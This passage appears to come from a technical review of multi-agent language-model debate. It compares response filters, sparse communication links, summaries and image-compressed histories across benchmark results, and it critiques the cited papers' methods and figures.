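Eight responses with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.8 independent ones, while four with a correlation of 0.1 count as 3.1. At a correlation of 0.5, adding more responses never raises the count above two.

The formula assumes that responses are unbiased, meaning that their errors cancel out on average. A shared misconception violates this assumption. The right answer to the gem problem is 595, but if the responses scatter around 225, collecting more independent ones gives a more precise estimate of 225. N_eff measures how much the responses repeat each other's random errors and does not detect an error they all share.

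The formula also compares groups whose responses are equally reliable, whereas a filter picks unusual responses out of an existing group. Suppose three of four agents agree and the filter keeps one response from each side. The share of right responses rises from a quarter to a half if the fourth agent was right, but falls from three quarters to a half if the majority was right.

In Hao and colleagues' results, agents were right 47 percentage points more often when two of their four peers were right than when one was, but 28 points less often than when three were. By this rough measure, turning every dispute into an even split would raise accuracy only if the majority was wrong in more than 37 percent of disputes. Questions with few right peers are also harder, so these figures overstate the peers' effect.

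### Results against broadcasting, voting and perplexity

The main experiments in *Hear Both Sides* used four agents, up to two exchanges and six of the seven benchmarks from Choi and colleagues' study. For each benchmark, the paper generally reports the score from whichever exchange did better. This favours debate over voting, because a vote has only one score. To avoid this, the last two columns of the table average the paper's detailed results at a fixed stopping point.

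| Average accuracy in percent | Vote, no debate | Everything sent | Perplexity filter | Diversity-aware, better exchange | Diversity-aware, after 1 | Diversity-aware, after 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9 | 52.9 | 52.0 | 55.9 | 54.5 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4 | 54.3 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 60.5 |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.5 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5 | 68.9 | 61.4 | 71.1 | 70.9 | 70.1 |

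Diversity-aware retention beat full transmission with all four models, even when both stopped after the same exchange. Its lead over the vote is less secure, since it was ahead with three models after one exchange and with two after the second. The vote's average for Qwen2.5-1.5B also looks too low. The GSM8K score in that average, 49.4 percent, is identical to the paper's score for two agents, and another table in the paper lists 60.4 percent for a four-agent vote.

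With eight agents, diversity-aware retention beat the vote with every model, by 1.7 to 2.8 points after one exchange and by 0.5 to 2.4 after two. But eight agents with one exchange write 16 responses, and the vote used only eight. It is fairer to compare the vote of eight with four agents and one exchange, which also produce eight responses. The vote then wins with every model, by 1.0 to 4.2 points. By this measure, the filter improves debate, but voting is still a better use of computation.

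The perplexity filter did worst with Llama-3.1-8B, where it scored 7.5 points below full transmission. On GSM8K it reached 64.1 percent, compared with 72.3 percent for a single agent. Its results were also unstable, with a standard deviation of up to 25 points between runs on arithmetic. This filter kept the half of the responses with the lowest perplexity, while the original in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* kept just one, so this isn't an exact retest.

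Larger models have shown a similar weakness. *SVR-MAD* (Jiang, Shahout and colleagues, 2026) gave olympiad problems to six agents built on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V3.1, then ranked their first responses by perplexity, by stated confidence and by the probability of the least likely token. When at least four agents were right, the top-ranked response was right 67 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the model and the measure. When only one agent was right, the figure fell to between 5 and 34 percent, compared with 17 percent for a random pick.

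### What produces the gain

*Hear Both Sides* illustrates its method with the sum 27 + 6 × 15 + 7 − 0 ÷ 22, which equals 124. Two of three Qwen2.5-1.5B agents answered 117, the total without the 7. Under full transmission, they still outvoted the correct agent after two exchanges. With diversity-aware retention, one of them switched to 124 after the first exchange and the other after the second. But the first to switch calculated 97 in its response before giving 124 as its final answer. It seems to have copied 124 rather than calculated it, and it might have copied a wrong answer just as easily.

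Tests that changed or removed parts of the method suggest that disagreement is only part of the explanation. The table gives accuracy on 100 arithmetic questions.

| Accuracy in percent | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything sent | 63.7 | 46.3 |
| Complete method | 74.7 | 79.7 |
| No uncertainty scores | 73.5 | 78.2 |
| No majority vote in the prompt | 69.0 | 75.0 |
| Filter keeps the most certain responses | 68.0 | 75.3 |
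| Filter keeps the most similar responses | 68.0 | 73.0 |
| Script removes duplicate answers | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| Filter writes out the responses it keeps | 57.0 | 74.0 |

With Qwen2.5-3B, filtering for similarity, the opposite of what the theory recommends, produced 80 percent of the complete method's gain over full transmission. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the filter kept an average of 3.7 of four responses on arithmetic, so most prompts changed little, yet accuracy rose by 11 points. Removing the majority vote from the prompt eliminated about half of that gain, although results for this variant varied widely between runs.

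Writing out the responses instead of returning index numbers lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 74.7 to 57.0 percent, which is lower than with full transmission. The larger model lost less accuracy, probably because it copies text more reliably.

The filter reduces how much the agents read, but it has to read every response itself. It removed 6 to 32 percent of the responses with four agents and 23 to 32 percent with eight. Under full transmission, four agents read a total of 16 responses per exchange, counting their own. If the filter keeps 92 percent, the agents read 14.7 and the filter reads another four, for a total of 18.7. The filter has to remove more than a quarter of the responses to reduce total reading with four agents, and more than an eighth with eight. In timed runs with four agents, each round took 3 to 14 percent longer with the filter.

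### Removing repeated answers

A script can filter for disagreement without another model. In *S²-MAD* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the script extracts the final answer from each response and discards any response whose answer matches the reading agent's own or one that agent has already received. If nothing is left, the agent skips the round and keeps its answer. In the gem problem, agent 2 would read only one of the two solutions that give 225. The system also divides the agents into groups that exchange summaries.

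The table shows results for five GPT-4 agents over four rounds. The numbers in parentheses are tokens per question, in thousands. The vote is among 40 independent responses.

| Accuracy in percent (thousands of tokens) | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, no debate | 94.3 (15.2) | 81.0 (27.9) | 88.4 (15.4) | 53.0 (90.0) |
| Everything sent | 93.3 (50.4) | 78.7 (70.9) | 90.8 (61.7) | 59.7 (109.6) |
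| Fixed sparse links | 93.0 (24.4) | 79.3 (59.5) | 91.5 (48.2) | 60.7 (97.8) |
| Repeated answers removed | 94.2 (2.8) | 77.3 (11.2) | 88.1 (4.7) | 60.8 (27.1) |

On GSM8K, the method used 94.5 percent fewer tokens than full transmission. Five separate answers account for about 1,900 of its 2,800 tokens, so on most questions the agents must have agreed at once and exchanged nothing. The paper reports a loss of accuracy of less than 2 percent, but on MMLU the loss was 2.7 points.

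Removing repeats can also reduce accuracy. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the complete system scored 85.6 percent, while the same system without the filter scored 87.6 percent but used nearly three times as many tokens. When agents read only one response per answer, they don't see how many others reached it. That information is useful because agreement between separate attempts is evidence that an answer is correct, which is why voting works. Diversity-aware retention restores some of it by putting the majority vote in the prompt.

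Another version of the filter compares embeddings of whole responses, and its results suggest that exchanging responses added little. With GPT-4o-mini on MATH, Zeng and colleagues got 69.0 percent accuracy when responses needed a similarity of at least 0.96 to count as repeats, and 74.5 percent when the threshold was 0.40. Most solutions to the same problem are probably at least that similar, so agents sent very little at the lower threshold. That version used 4,200 tokens per question, while full transmission used 78,700 and scored 72.3 percent.

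In 2026, Jiang and colleagues retested the method on harder problems from olympiads and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. They left out all questions on which the six agents agreed from the start. The filter saves the most tokens on those questions, so leaving them out reduced its advantage. The filter used 20 to 39 percent fewer tokens than GroupDebate, which splits agents into small groups. It beat a vote among the six first responses by 2.6 to 7.1 points, but used three to eight times as many tokens. The retest did not compare the filter with full transmission or with a larger vote that used the same number of tokens.

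Their own method, SVR-MAD, tests the most promising agent by showing it the strongest responses that contradict it, one at a time, and recording whether it keeps its answer. The survival rate is the number of times the agent kept its answer minus the number of times it changed it, divided by the number of challenges. An agent that keeps its answer in three of four challenges has a survival rate of (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. The debate ends once an agent's survival rate passes a threshold.

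When only one of the six agents was right, the agent with the highest survival rate was the correct one 47 to 49 percent of the time, 15 to 22 percentage points better than the best confidence measure. SVR-MAD matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of the best competing debate method in all four tests while using 38 to 61 percent fewer tokens. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that sticks to a wrong answer can still get a high score.

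### Fixed links between agents

The simplest way to reduce how much agents read is to decide before the debate who reads whom. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* arranged six GPT-3.5 agents in patterns where each read two to five others. When each agent reads two others, the agents form a ring and read only their neighbours. All patterns started from the same first responses, which removed much of the random variation between patterns.

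| Peers each agent reads | Algebra problems from MATH, percent | GSM8K, percent | Input tokens saved, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (everyone) | 64.0 | 84.5 | (baseline) |
| 4 | 67.5 | 83.5 | 13 to 15 |
| 3 | 63.0 | 86.5 | 29 |
| 2 (ring) | 66.0 | 84.5 | 42 to 44 |

Accuracy follows no clear trend as the number of links falls, and with 100 questions per benchmark, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The saving is much more certain, because an agent in the ring reads three responses instead of six, counting its own, which halves its reading apart from the question and the instructions. Random links did about as well as fixed ones on GSM8K. When each agent had a 40 percent chance of seeing any given response, accuracy was 84.0 percent and the saving was 47 percent.

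The paper gives two reasons why fewer links might do no harm. For three GSM8K questions, it measured how often an agent answered correctly after reading different numbers of right and wrong solutions. Reading more solutions helped on easy questions, where most of them were right, and misled the agent on hard ones, where most were wrong. Sparse groups also took more rounds to agree unanimously. Agents rarely changed their answers after that, so fewer links left more time for corrections.

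Links matter more when the agents are unequal. Five Mistral 7B agents and one GPT-3.5 agent judged which of two chatbot replies was less harmful. Their accuracy was 67.0 percent with GPT-3.5 at the centre of a star-shaped network and 65.8 percent with it at the edge. From the centre, its responses reached every other agent in one exchange instead of two.

Later tests provide stronger evidence for the savings than for a gain in accuracy. *Hear Both Sides* also ran its experiments with sparse links. Compared with full transmission, sparse links raised the average accuracy of ordinary debate by 1.1 and 4.5 points for the two Qwen models and by 0.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered it by 1.9 for Falcon3-7B. Adding diversity-aware retention raised the averages by 1.4 to 3.5 points over sparse links alone, so the two methods can work together.

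### Choosing links during the debate

Several newer systems choose links as the debate proceeds, because a fixed link can't adapt to what an agent writes. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026), for example, bases the choice on the agents' confidence, past reliability and disagreement. Wang, Li and colleagues compared several ways of choosing links in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) to find out whether such control is worth the trouble. With each method, eight copies of one model debated for 14 rounds, and every agent read two others per round.

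| GPT-4o-mini, average of five benchmarks | Accuracy in percent | Thousands of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ring | 76.3 | 57.3 |
| Two random peers, new each round | 76.9 | 57.4 |
| One fixed neighbour, one random peer | 77.1 | 57.5 |
| Links chosen by how much agents disagree | 76.5 | 57.3 |
| Links learned from separate questions | 76.3 | 57.6 |
| Two random peers, stopped at round 3 | 77.3 | 12.4 |

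The methods of choosing links differ by less than a point, so the more elaborate ones have no clear advantage over picking peers at random. Stopping at round 3, after two exchanges, cut token use by nearly four fifths without lowering average accuracy. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer model, accuracy on GPQA fell from 58.7 percent at round 3 to 54.7 percent at round 14. But GPT-4.1 improved on GSM8K with more rounds, from 91.3 percent at round 3 to 96.0 percent at the end.

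Wang and colleagues tested neither full transmission nor a vote on the first responses, so their experiment can't show whether reading two peers' responses is better than reading all seven or none.

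## Replacing the dialogue with a summary

A filter shortens the prompt by leaving out whole responses. A summary can keep something from every response in even less space, but a model has to write it, and the agents can no longer check the original wording.

### Choices in designing a summary

The designer of a summarising debate has five questions to settle:

- Does the agents' own model write the summary, or does a separate model?
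- Do all agents read the same summary, or does each get its own summary of the others' responses?
- Does the summary cover only the last round or the whole debate?
- Does it list the answers and how many agents support each?
- Do older summaries stay in the prompt, drop out, or go into the next summary?

Writing a separate summary for each agent can take more input tokens than copying every response in full. Suppose three agents write 650-token responses, each summary has 100 tokens, and each agent also rereads its own last response. With full copies of the last round, the agents read 5,850 tokens per exchange. With one shared summary, the summariser reads 1,950 tokens and the agents read 2,250, for a total of 4,200. With separate summaries, the summariser reads the other two agents' responses for each agent, or 3,900 tokens, and the total rises to 6,150. For ten agents, the totals are 65,000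 tokens with full copies, 14,000 with a shared summary and 66,000 with separate summaries.

Writing a separate summary of the last round for each agent therefore doesn't reduce the total amount of reading, because a model still has to read every response once per agent. It only shortens the agents' own prompts. The total can fall if agents keep their history, because in later rounds they reread short summaries instead of full responses.

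Summarising old summaries keeps the prompt short, but each rewriting can lose information. If each rewriting keeps a given step of reasoning with probability 0.9, a step from round 1 of a five-round debate survives all four rewritings with probability 0.66.

### Summaries as a way around the context window

Du and colleagues introduced summaries because, with five or more agents, the copied responses no longer fitted into the context window of gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. They had the same model condense the responses into a single text. They report that this also made debates with many agents more accurate than copying the responses did.

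Summaries may also account for some of the steady improvement in arithmetic accuracy that Du and colleagues saw as they added agents, because the larger groups read summaries while the smaller ones read full responses. They also noticed that agents in long debates mostly responded to the latest messages, and suggested summarising the early rounds as a possible remedy.

ChatEval uses an extra model that takes no part in the debate. After each round, this model summarises the discussion so far, and the script adds the summary to every agent's history. All agents therefore get the same account of the debate, including any mistakes.

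### Separate summaries for each agent

The clearest evidence for summaries comes from *Multiagent Finetuning*, which trains copies of a model on their own debates. Some copies learn to write first answers, and others, called critics, learn to revise them. Each critic reads a summary of the other agents' last responses. To test whether the summaries help, the researchers replaced them with the full responses. The table shows results for three agents and two rounds, on 500 problems per benchmark.

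| Accuracy in percent, summary / full text | Arithmetic | GSM8K | MATH (three easiest levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.6 / 99.2 | 85.6 / 82.2 | 60.6 / 51.7 |
| Phi-3 (4B) | 99.4 / 98.8 | 88.6 / 84.4 | 58.8 / 55.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.6 / 21.8 | 58.4 / 56.0 | 22.5 / 20.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.0 / 50.4 | 88.6 / 83.2 | 57.4 / 51.6 |

Summaries did better in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 0.9 points on arithmetic, 3.9 on GSM8K and 5.2 on MATH. Most of the differences are less than two standard errors, but chance would rarely favour the same method all twelve times. A limited context window can't explain the gain, because each agent had only two other responses to read. The paper attributes the gain to summaries removing redundant material and keeping the important points. Huang and colleagues similarly found that models in ordinary chats often answered better when they saw one-sentence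 summaries of their earlier replies.

Untrained agents may not benefit as much from summaries. The critics learned from debates that used summaries, so if the researchers didn't retrain them for the full-text condition, part of the drop in performance would come from the unfamiliar prompts.

### Summaries between groups

*GroupDebate* combines full responses with summaries. The script divides the agents into groups at random, and the debate then goes through these steps:

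1. Every agent answers the question independently.
2. Agents read the full responses of the others in their group and answer again.
3. A model summarises each group's latest responses in at most 80 words and lists the final answers at the end.
4. Every agent reads the summaries from all the groups and answers again.

Longer debates repeat steps 2 to 4, and agents see only the newest set of summaries. The ordinary debate used for comparison also relied on summaries, because full responses would have overflowed the context window. There, each agent got a separate summary after every round and kept all the earlier ones. Both kinds of debate had three rounds and used five copies of gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 as agents.

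| Accuracy in percent (thousands of tokens) | Arithmetic | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 40 responses | 96.1 (4.9) | 90.1 (9.4) | 67.1 (10.1) | 33.4 (18.0) |
| Debate with separate summaries | 96.2 (12.1) | 86.7 (13.7) | 63.8 (16.8) | 35.3 (21.6) |
| Debate in groups | 98.1 (9.9) | 90.4 (9.2) | 78.3 (11.6) | 38.4 (14.6) |

The group debate used 19 to 33 percent fewer tokens than the ordinary debate, partly because it needed fewer summaries. Both debates needed 15 calls for the agents' responses, but the ordinary debate needed ten more for summaries and the group debate needed two more.

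MMLU is the only benchmark where the groups' lead over the ordinary debate is clearly larger than the variation between runs. On the other three, the groups led by 2 to 4 points, which is less than two standard errors. A vote among 40 independent responses came within 0.3 points of the groups on GSM8K and used about as many tokens.

The paper credits the higher accuracy to the diversity of views that separate groups preserve. In a test on MMLU with eight agents and four rounds, four pairs did better than two groups of four, which fits this explanation. But the groups may have beaten ordinary debate because their agents could check some complete solutions. In a three-round debate, agents in groups read full responses once and summaries once, while agents in the ordinary debate read only summaries. Since both debates use summaries, the experiment can't show whether summaries are better or worse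 than full text.

Another test compared keeping all earlier summaries with keeping only the latest. Dropping the old ones saved tokens and left accuracy almost unchanged, probably because the agents' latest responses already contained whatever was useful in them.

### A summary that may not state any answer

In *Remember and Reweight*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead use summaries to compare debates. Their agents have a memory of past debates on other questions. Before each new response, a script looks for past debates that resemble the current one and adds them to the prompt. For this comparison, a model describes each round in two sentences. One gives the distribution of positions and any changes since the last round, and the other names the argument or disagreement driving the debate.

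The instructions forbid answers, numbers, formulas, variable names and agents' names in this summary, and any judgement about who is right. The summary may refer only to a majority and a minority, or to positions in general terms. This suits memory search, because the numbers in one problem don't help find a similar debate about another. The model also receives the previous summary, with instructions not to repeat it.

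The agents still read each other's full responses, so the summary doesn't have to convey the argument. With three agents and up to three rounds, the complete method averaged 60.7 percent over four benchmarks using Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 57.1 for ordinary debate and 59.3 for a vote among nine responses. With Qwen3-8B, the method scored 78.0 percent and ordinary debate 77.1, and with Gemma-3-4B the scores were 50.5 and 48.4.

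The summaries can account for only a small part of these gains. When Jin and colleagues chose past debates only by how similar their questions were, average accuracy in a smaller test fell from 66.3 to 64.7 percent. That change removed the summary from the search along with several other features, so the summary alone probably contributed less than 1.6 points. On economics questions, writing the summaries used 1,900 to 2,800 tokens per question, while a complete ordinary debate used 4,400 to 7,000.

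### What a summary can leave out

In the three-agent version of the gem problem, agents 1 and 3 assume 40 rubies and answer 225. Only agent 2 subtracts 35 from 175 and reaches the correct total of 595. A model that follows the 80-word format might write this invented summary:

> All agents agree that there are fewer rubies than diamonds. Two of them take 40 rubies and reach a total of 225, while one reaches a higher total. The majority answer is 225. (225)

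The summary contains only true statements, but it leaves out the subtraction and the correct answer. Agent 1 learns that another agent also got 40 rubies and is given no reason to doubt that answer. A summariser that understands the whole discussion can still cause this by giving more space to what most agents wrote, as summaries of discussions normally do.

Separate summaries give the minority somewhat more weight. Agent 1's summary would cover only agents 2 and 3, so the right and the wrong answer would have one supporter each. Dividing the agents into groups can also help. If agents 1 and 3 were in one group and agent 2 in another, the summary of agent 2's group could use up to 80 words, however many agents in other groups disagreed. But if agent 2 shared a group with agent 1 or 3, its solution would again have to share a summary with the opposing one.

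A summary in the style of Jin and colleagues might describe a majority and a minority who disagree about how to read a comparison between two quantities. It would leave out every number but still direct the agents to the sentence in the question that agents 1 and 3 misread. An agent could then solve the problem again without knowing which answer was more popular. Jin and colleagues didn't test summaries in this role.

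Leaving out repetition can also be useful. In the earlier example of Estornell and Liu's echo chambers, reading one right response and two wrong ones lowered the right idea's share from 60 to 43 percent. If a summary merges the two wrong responses into one statement, the weights become 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the right idea stays at 60 percent. This works only if the summary describes both positions equally well, and mentioning that two agents support the wrong one could undo the benefit.

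### What a summary can get wrong

Summaries can also contain claims that no agent made. In the debates that Du and colleagues printed in full, agents often restated each other's solutions before giving a new answer, and several of these restatements include such claims. Restating a solution is the same kind of task as writing a separate summary, and the same model wrote the summaries for the larger groups.

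One of them is in the original gem debate. In round 1, agent 1 wrote the number of emeralds as 2(x − 35), where x is the number of rubies. In round 2, it described this as twice the number of rubies minus 35 and calculated 2 × 140 − 35 = 245. The original formula would have given 210 emeralds and a total of 525. Agent 1's new answer of 560, which neither agent had given before, therefore came partly from dropping the brackets when it restated the formula.

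A mix-up of this kind can make the group lose a correct answer. In another problem, Courtney reports an audience of 48, which overstates the true number by 20 percent. Agent 1 correctly solved 1.2x = 48 and got 40. Agent 2 took 20 percent off 48 and got 38.4. In round 2, agent 1 rejected the other agent's solution and said it would use the first solution, but then wrote out agent 2's calculation. Both agents finished with 38.

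In a third debate, about hotel laundry, agent 2 counted nine items per room instead of fifteen. Agent 1 wrongly wrote that agent 2 had the right number per room and had made a mistake only in the final multiplication. Agent 1's error did no harm in this case, because both agents reached the correct total of 1,200.

Du and colleagues chose these debates as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how often such errors occur. The model dates from March 2023, and current models should make far fewer of these errors. Small models may still summarise unreliably. The filter in *Hear Both Sides* lost almost 18 points on arithmetic when a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to write out the responses it kept, which is easier than summarising them.

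Errors in a summary are harder to correct than errors in a response. An agent that reads agent 2's full solution to the laundry problem can see the count of nine items and check it. An agent that reads only a summary containing agent 1's account of that solution would look for a mistake in the multiplication. It can still solve the problem from scratch, but it can't discover that the summary is wrong.

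### Full text, a summary or an image

*Cross-Modal Memory Compression for Efficient Multi-Agent Debate* directly compares full transmission with summaries and with a third option, in which agents read the debate as an image. Its method, DebateOCR, has three steps between rounds:

1. A script prints all earlier responses onto one image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with a label for each agent and a line between rounds.
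2. Two existing image-processing models and a small trained network convert the image into 256 vision tokens, which are lists of numbers that a language model can process like text tokens.
3. The script puts these tokens into each agent's prompt in place of the responses.

The small network learns from about 85,000 text samples. During training, the language model has to reproduce each text from its image, and only the small network changes. Like a written summary, an image replaces the responses with a shorter input that may lose details.

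In the summary condition, a language model condensed the history after every round and pointed out where the agents agreed and disagreed. Three agents debated for five rounds in all conditions. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on GSM8K, the results were as follows:

| | Accuracy in percent | Thousands of tokens | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 77.6 | 59.2 | 131.1 |
| Written summary | 80.2 | 19.6 | 138.8 |
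| Image | 81.3 | 4.5 | 58.2 |

Summaries cut the number of tokens by two thirds but took slightly longer than passing on the full text. A model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another, and the agents can't start the next round until the summary is finished.

The next table gives accuracy in percent for all four models, in the order full text, summary, image.

| | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA |
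|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-8B | 67.5 / 68.5 / 70.5 | 42.5 / 43.1 / 44.2 | 22.1 / 23.3 / 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.6 / 80.2 / 81.3 | 44.8 / 45.1 / 46.8 | 32.6 / 33.8 / 34.8 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 78.2 / 78.8 / 79.8 | 45.2 / 46.7 / 47.1 | 33.0 / 33.9 / 34.4 |
| Pixtral-12B | 79.4 / 81.5 / 82.8 | 49.2 / 51.8 / 53.6 | 36.4 / 37.9 / 38.3 |

Summaries beat full text in all twelve cases, by 1.3 points on average, and images beat summaries in eleven, by 1.0 point on average. Individual differences on GPQA are weak evidence because the standard error there is about two points. InternVL-8B also scored below the 25 percent expected from random guessing among four options, so its GPQA results don't show how well it used the debate.

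### Problems with the comparison

Qwen's full-text agents were at a disadvantage in round 5 because they read a truncated history. The paper mentions truncation only for Qwen. If the other models read the complete history, they provide a fairer comparison between summaries and full text. With those models, using summaries raised GSM8K scores by 0.6 to 2.1 points.

The accuracy figures for MATH also contradict each other. In the main results and in a comparison of image encoders, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 46.8 percent with images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. In a test of different image sizes, it scores 76.3 percent with the same image size, number of agents and number of rounds. The paper doesn't explain the difference of almost 30 points.

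The reported times are unusually regular. For every model and method, MATH took 1.10 times as long as GSM8K, and GPQA took 1.15 times as long. In all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, summaries took 1.06 times as long as full text, and images took 0.44 times as long. Separate measurements of four models would be very unlikely to agree to two decimal places. Most of the times were probably calculated from a few measurements, so the twelve cases don't independently confirm that summaries are slower.

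The paper's claim that the images contained the complete debate is also doubtful. According to the paper, the script used 12-point Arial with a line spacing of 1.2. Even at one pixel per point, an image of this size holds about 70 lines of roughly 170 characters, or around 3,000 tokens. The history in round 5 was nearly 8,000 tokens, more than twice as long. Either the script used smaller type than the paper states, or part of the history was missing.

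The test of image sizes suggests that this may not have mattered much. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has room for perhaps 140 tokens at the same type size, less than a quarter of one response, and shrinking a full page to that size would make it unreadable. Yet accuracy with these images was 71.2 percent, only five points below the result for the standard size. If that table is reliable, the agents' accuracy came mostly from solving the problem again in every round and little from what they read.

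The experiment didn't include a control group that answered repeatedly without reading anything, which would have tested this directly. It also didn't include a vote among as many responses as a debate produces. Three agents write 15 responses in five rounds, but a vote among only eight first responses scored 78.8 percent on GSM8K with Qwen. That is higher than full-text debate, 1.4 points lower than debate with summaries and 2.5 points lower than debate with images.

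### The theorem about recovering lost information

The paper also offers a theorem that might explain why compression does so little harm. Each agent's compressed history may lack something important, but different agents should lose different things, so the group would retain nearly everything. The theorem applies to any form of compression, including written summaries.

Let p be the probability that compression preserves the information an agent needs for the right answer, apart from a small loss. If p is above one half and the losses are independent, the probability that most of the K agents keep their information has a lower limit:

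```
P(most agents keep their information)  ≥  1 − exp( −2K(p − 1/2)² )
```

The lower bound approaches 1 as the number of agents grows, but it is very loose for small groups. With p = 0.8 and three agents, the bound is only 0.42, although the exact probability is 0.90. At the same p, it takes 17 agents for the bound to reach 0.95.

The proof's weakest premise is independence, which requires every agent to have its own compressed history. In DebateOCR, all agents read the same image. If that image lacks the subtraction in the gem problem, no agent can recover it from another agent's copy. The same is true of ChatEval's shared summary. The table gives exact probabilities that most agents have the information they need.

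| Number of agents | Separate compressions, p = 0.8 | Separate compressions, p = 0.4 | One shared compression, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 17 | 0.997 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

If all the agents receive the same summary, adding agents doesn't help. Separate summaries, like those in *Multiagent Finetuning*, are closer to independent. They still aren't independent if one model writes them all from mostly the same responses, because a step it omits from one summary as unimportant will probably be missing from the others.

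The table also shows why p has to be above one half, since at p = 0.4 adding agents makes it less likely that most of them have the information. *Cross-Modal Memory Compression* estimates p at 0.7 to 0.9 and refers to a recovery accuracy of more than 90 percent in its main results. But those results contain only the accuracy of the final answers, which is 44 to 54 percent on MATH and 23 to 38 percent on GPQA with images, and don't measure how much of the debate survives compression.

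Even a measured average of p could be misleading, because p depends on the question. If all the agents solve a problem in the same way, almost any summary will include the solution. If only one agent is right and several others agree on a different solution, p may well fall below one half. A vote also fails on these questions, so an exchange of reasoning would be most valuable there. A direct test would take debates in which exactly one agent is right and count how often the summary still contains the step that leads to that agent's answer.

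After this step, the proof also assumes that the group's final answer contains at least as much information as the best-informed agent has, which a majority vote doesn't guarantee. In the gem problem, agent 2 has everything it needs to reach 595, but the vote still returns 225.

According to the theorem, compression also improves debate by removing irrelevant features such as an agent's writing style. The detailed proof requires the fraction of this material that survives compression to be less than 1/K, where K is the number of agents. The paper's estimate of this fraction is 0.1 to 0.2. By that estimate, the condition stops holding once the group reaches a size between five and ten agents, although the theorem is supposed to explain why larger groups tolerate compression better.

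## When each agent holds different evidence

In an ordinary debate, every agent's prompt contains the complete question, so if a filter or summary drops a good argument, another agent can still work it out. That isn't possible when each agent holds facts the others lack. Suppose that in the gem problem only agent 1 knows there are 175 diamonds, only agent 2 knows there are 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and only agent 3 knows there are twice as many emeralds as rubies. No agent can reach 595 alone, so a vote on their first answers wouldn't help. If agent 2's response doesn't reach agents 1 and 3, they can't solve the problem however well they reason.

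*Augmenting Multi-Agent Communication with State Delta Trajectory* uses the term "information asymmetry" for tasks in which each agent holds different evidence. In its version, two agents each hold three of six documents and question each other for up to five rounds.

Filters that work in ordinary debates can be especially harmful when agents hold different evidence. An agent with only part of the evidence has good reason to be unsure, so a confidence filter may drop the response that contains the decisive fact. A filter that removes repeated answers would discard a response that supports the same answer with a different fact. Facts are also repeated less often, so dropping a response is more likely to lose one entirely. If a rule drops each response independently with probability 0.3, a fact that only one agent mentions is lost with probability 0.3, compared with 0.027 for a fact that three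 agents mention.

### Splitting a hospital record and the evidence for a claim

*Beyond Frameworks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of passing on the discussion in two tasks where each agent held different evidence. All the agents were copies of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

In the discharge task, five agents each read a different part of a patient's hospital record: the course of the stay, the surgery, the test results, the medications or the social history. They had to predict whether the patient died, went to a care facility, went home with nursing or similar help, or went home without it. In the fact-checking task, each agent read one sentence of evidence about a claim. One claim was that season 5 of the television series *Ray Donovan* was its last. One agent read that the broadcaster cancelled the series after seven seasons, which refutes the claim, while the other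 five read less relevant sentences, such as one giving the date of the first season.

The discharge task depends less on combining facts than it seems to. When the agents worked alone, the one that read the course of the stay was right 60.8 percent of the time, while the other four scored between 33.7 and 41.2 percent. In the example that Wang and colleagues print, the course of the stay mentions that the patient "was discharged to rehab", which nearly reveals the answer. In fact-checking, an agent with a relevant sentence was right 88.7 percent of the time, compared with 19.2 percent for an agent with an irrelevant one. The group's accuracy in both tasks therefore depends a lot on whether it gives enough weight to the agent with the most useful evidence.

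### Last-round logs and self-written summaries

In the log condition, agents read all the responses from the last round in full. In the summary condition, each agent also read a summary it had written of the earlier discussion. The agents either spoke all at once or took turns in a fixed or random order. When they took turns, they also read what others had already written in the current round. A discussion ended when the agents agreed, or with a majority vote if they reached the maximum number of rounds.

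The tables show averages per question, with the log condition before the slash and the summary condition after it. The last column is an efficiency measure, explained below.

| Fact-checking | Accuracy in percent | Tokens read | Tokens written | Rounds | Normalised ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 49.3 / 81.4 | 28,099 / 20,074 | 1,990 / 6,780 | 6.28 / 3.46 | 0.06 / 0.08 |
| Fixed order | 70.4 / 84.4 | 13,361 / 14,600 | 1,155 / 3,073 | 3.35 / 2.00 | 0.18 / 0.15 |
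| Random order | 68.8 / 77.9 | 15,368 / 13,125 | 1,284 / 2,901 | 3.99 / 2.14 | 0.16 / 0.15 |

| Discharge | Accuracy in percent | Tokens read | Tokens written | Rounds | Normalised ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 50.7 / 46.2 | 25,663 / 52,400 | 2,184 / 15,568 | 3.28 / 4.43 | 0.21 / 0.06 |
| Fixed order | 57.8 / 59.8 | 6,470 / 15,057 | 854 / 3,046 | 1.30 / 1.56 | 0.82 / 0.31 |
| Random order | 45.2 / 46.7 | 9,531 / 19,673 | 1,127 / 4,100 | 1.65 / 1.81 | 0.45 / 0.18 |

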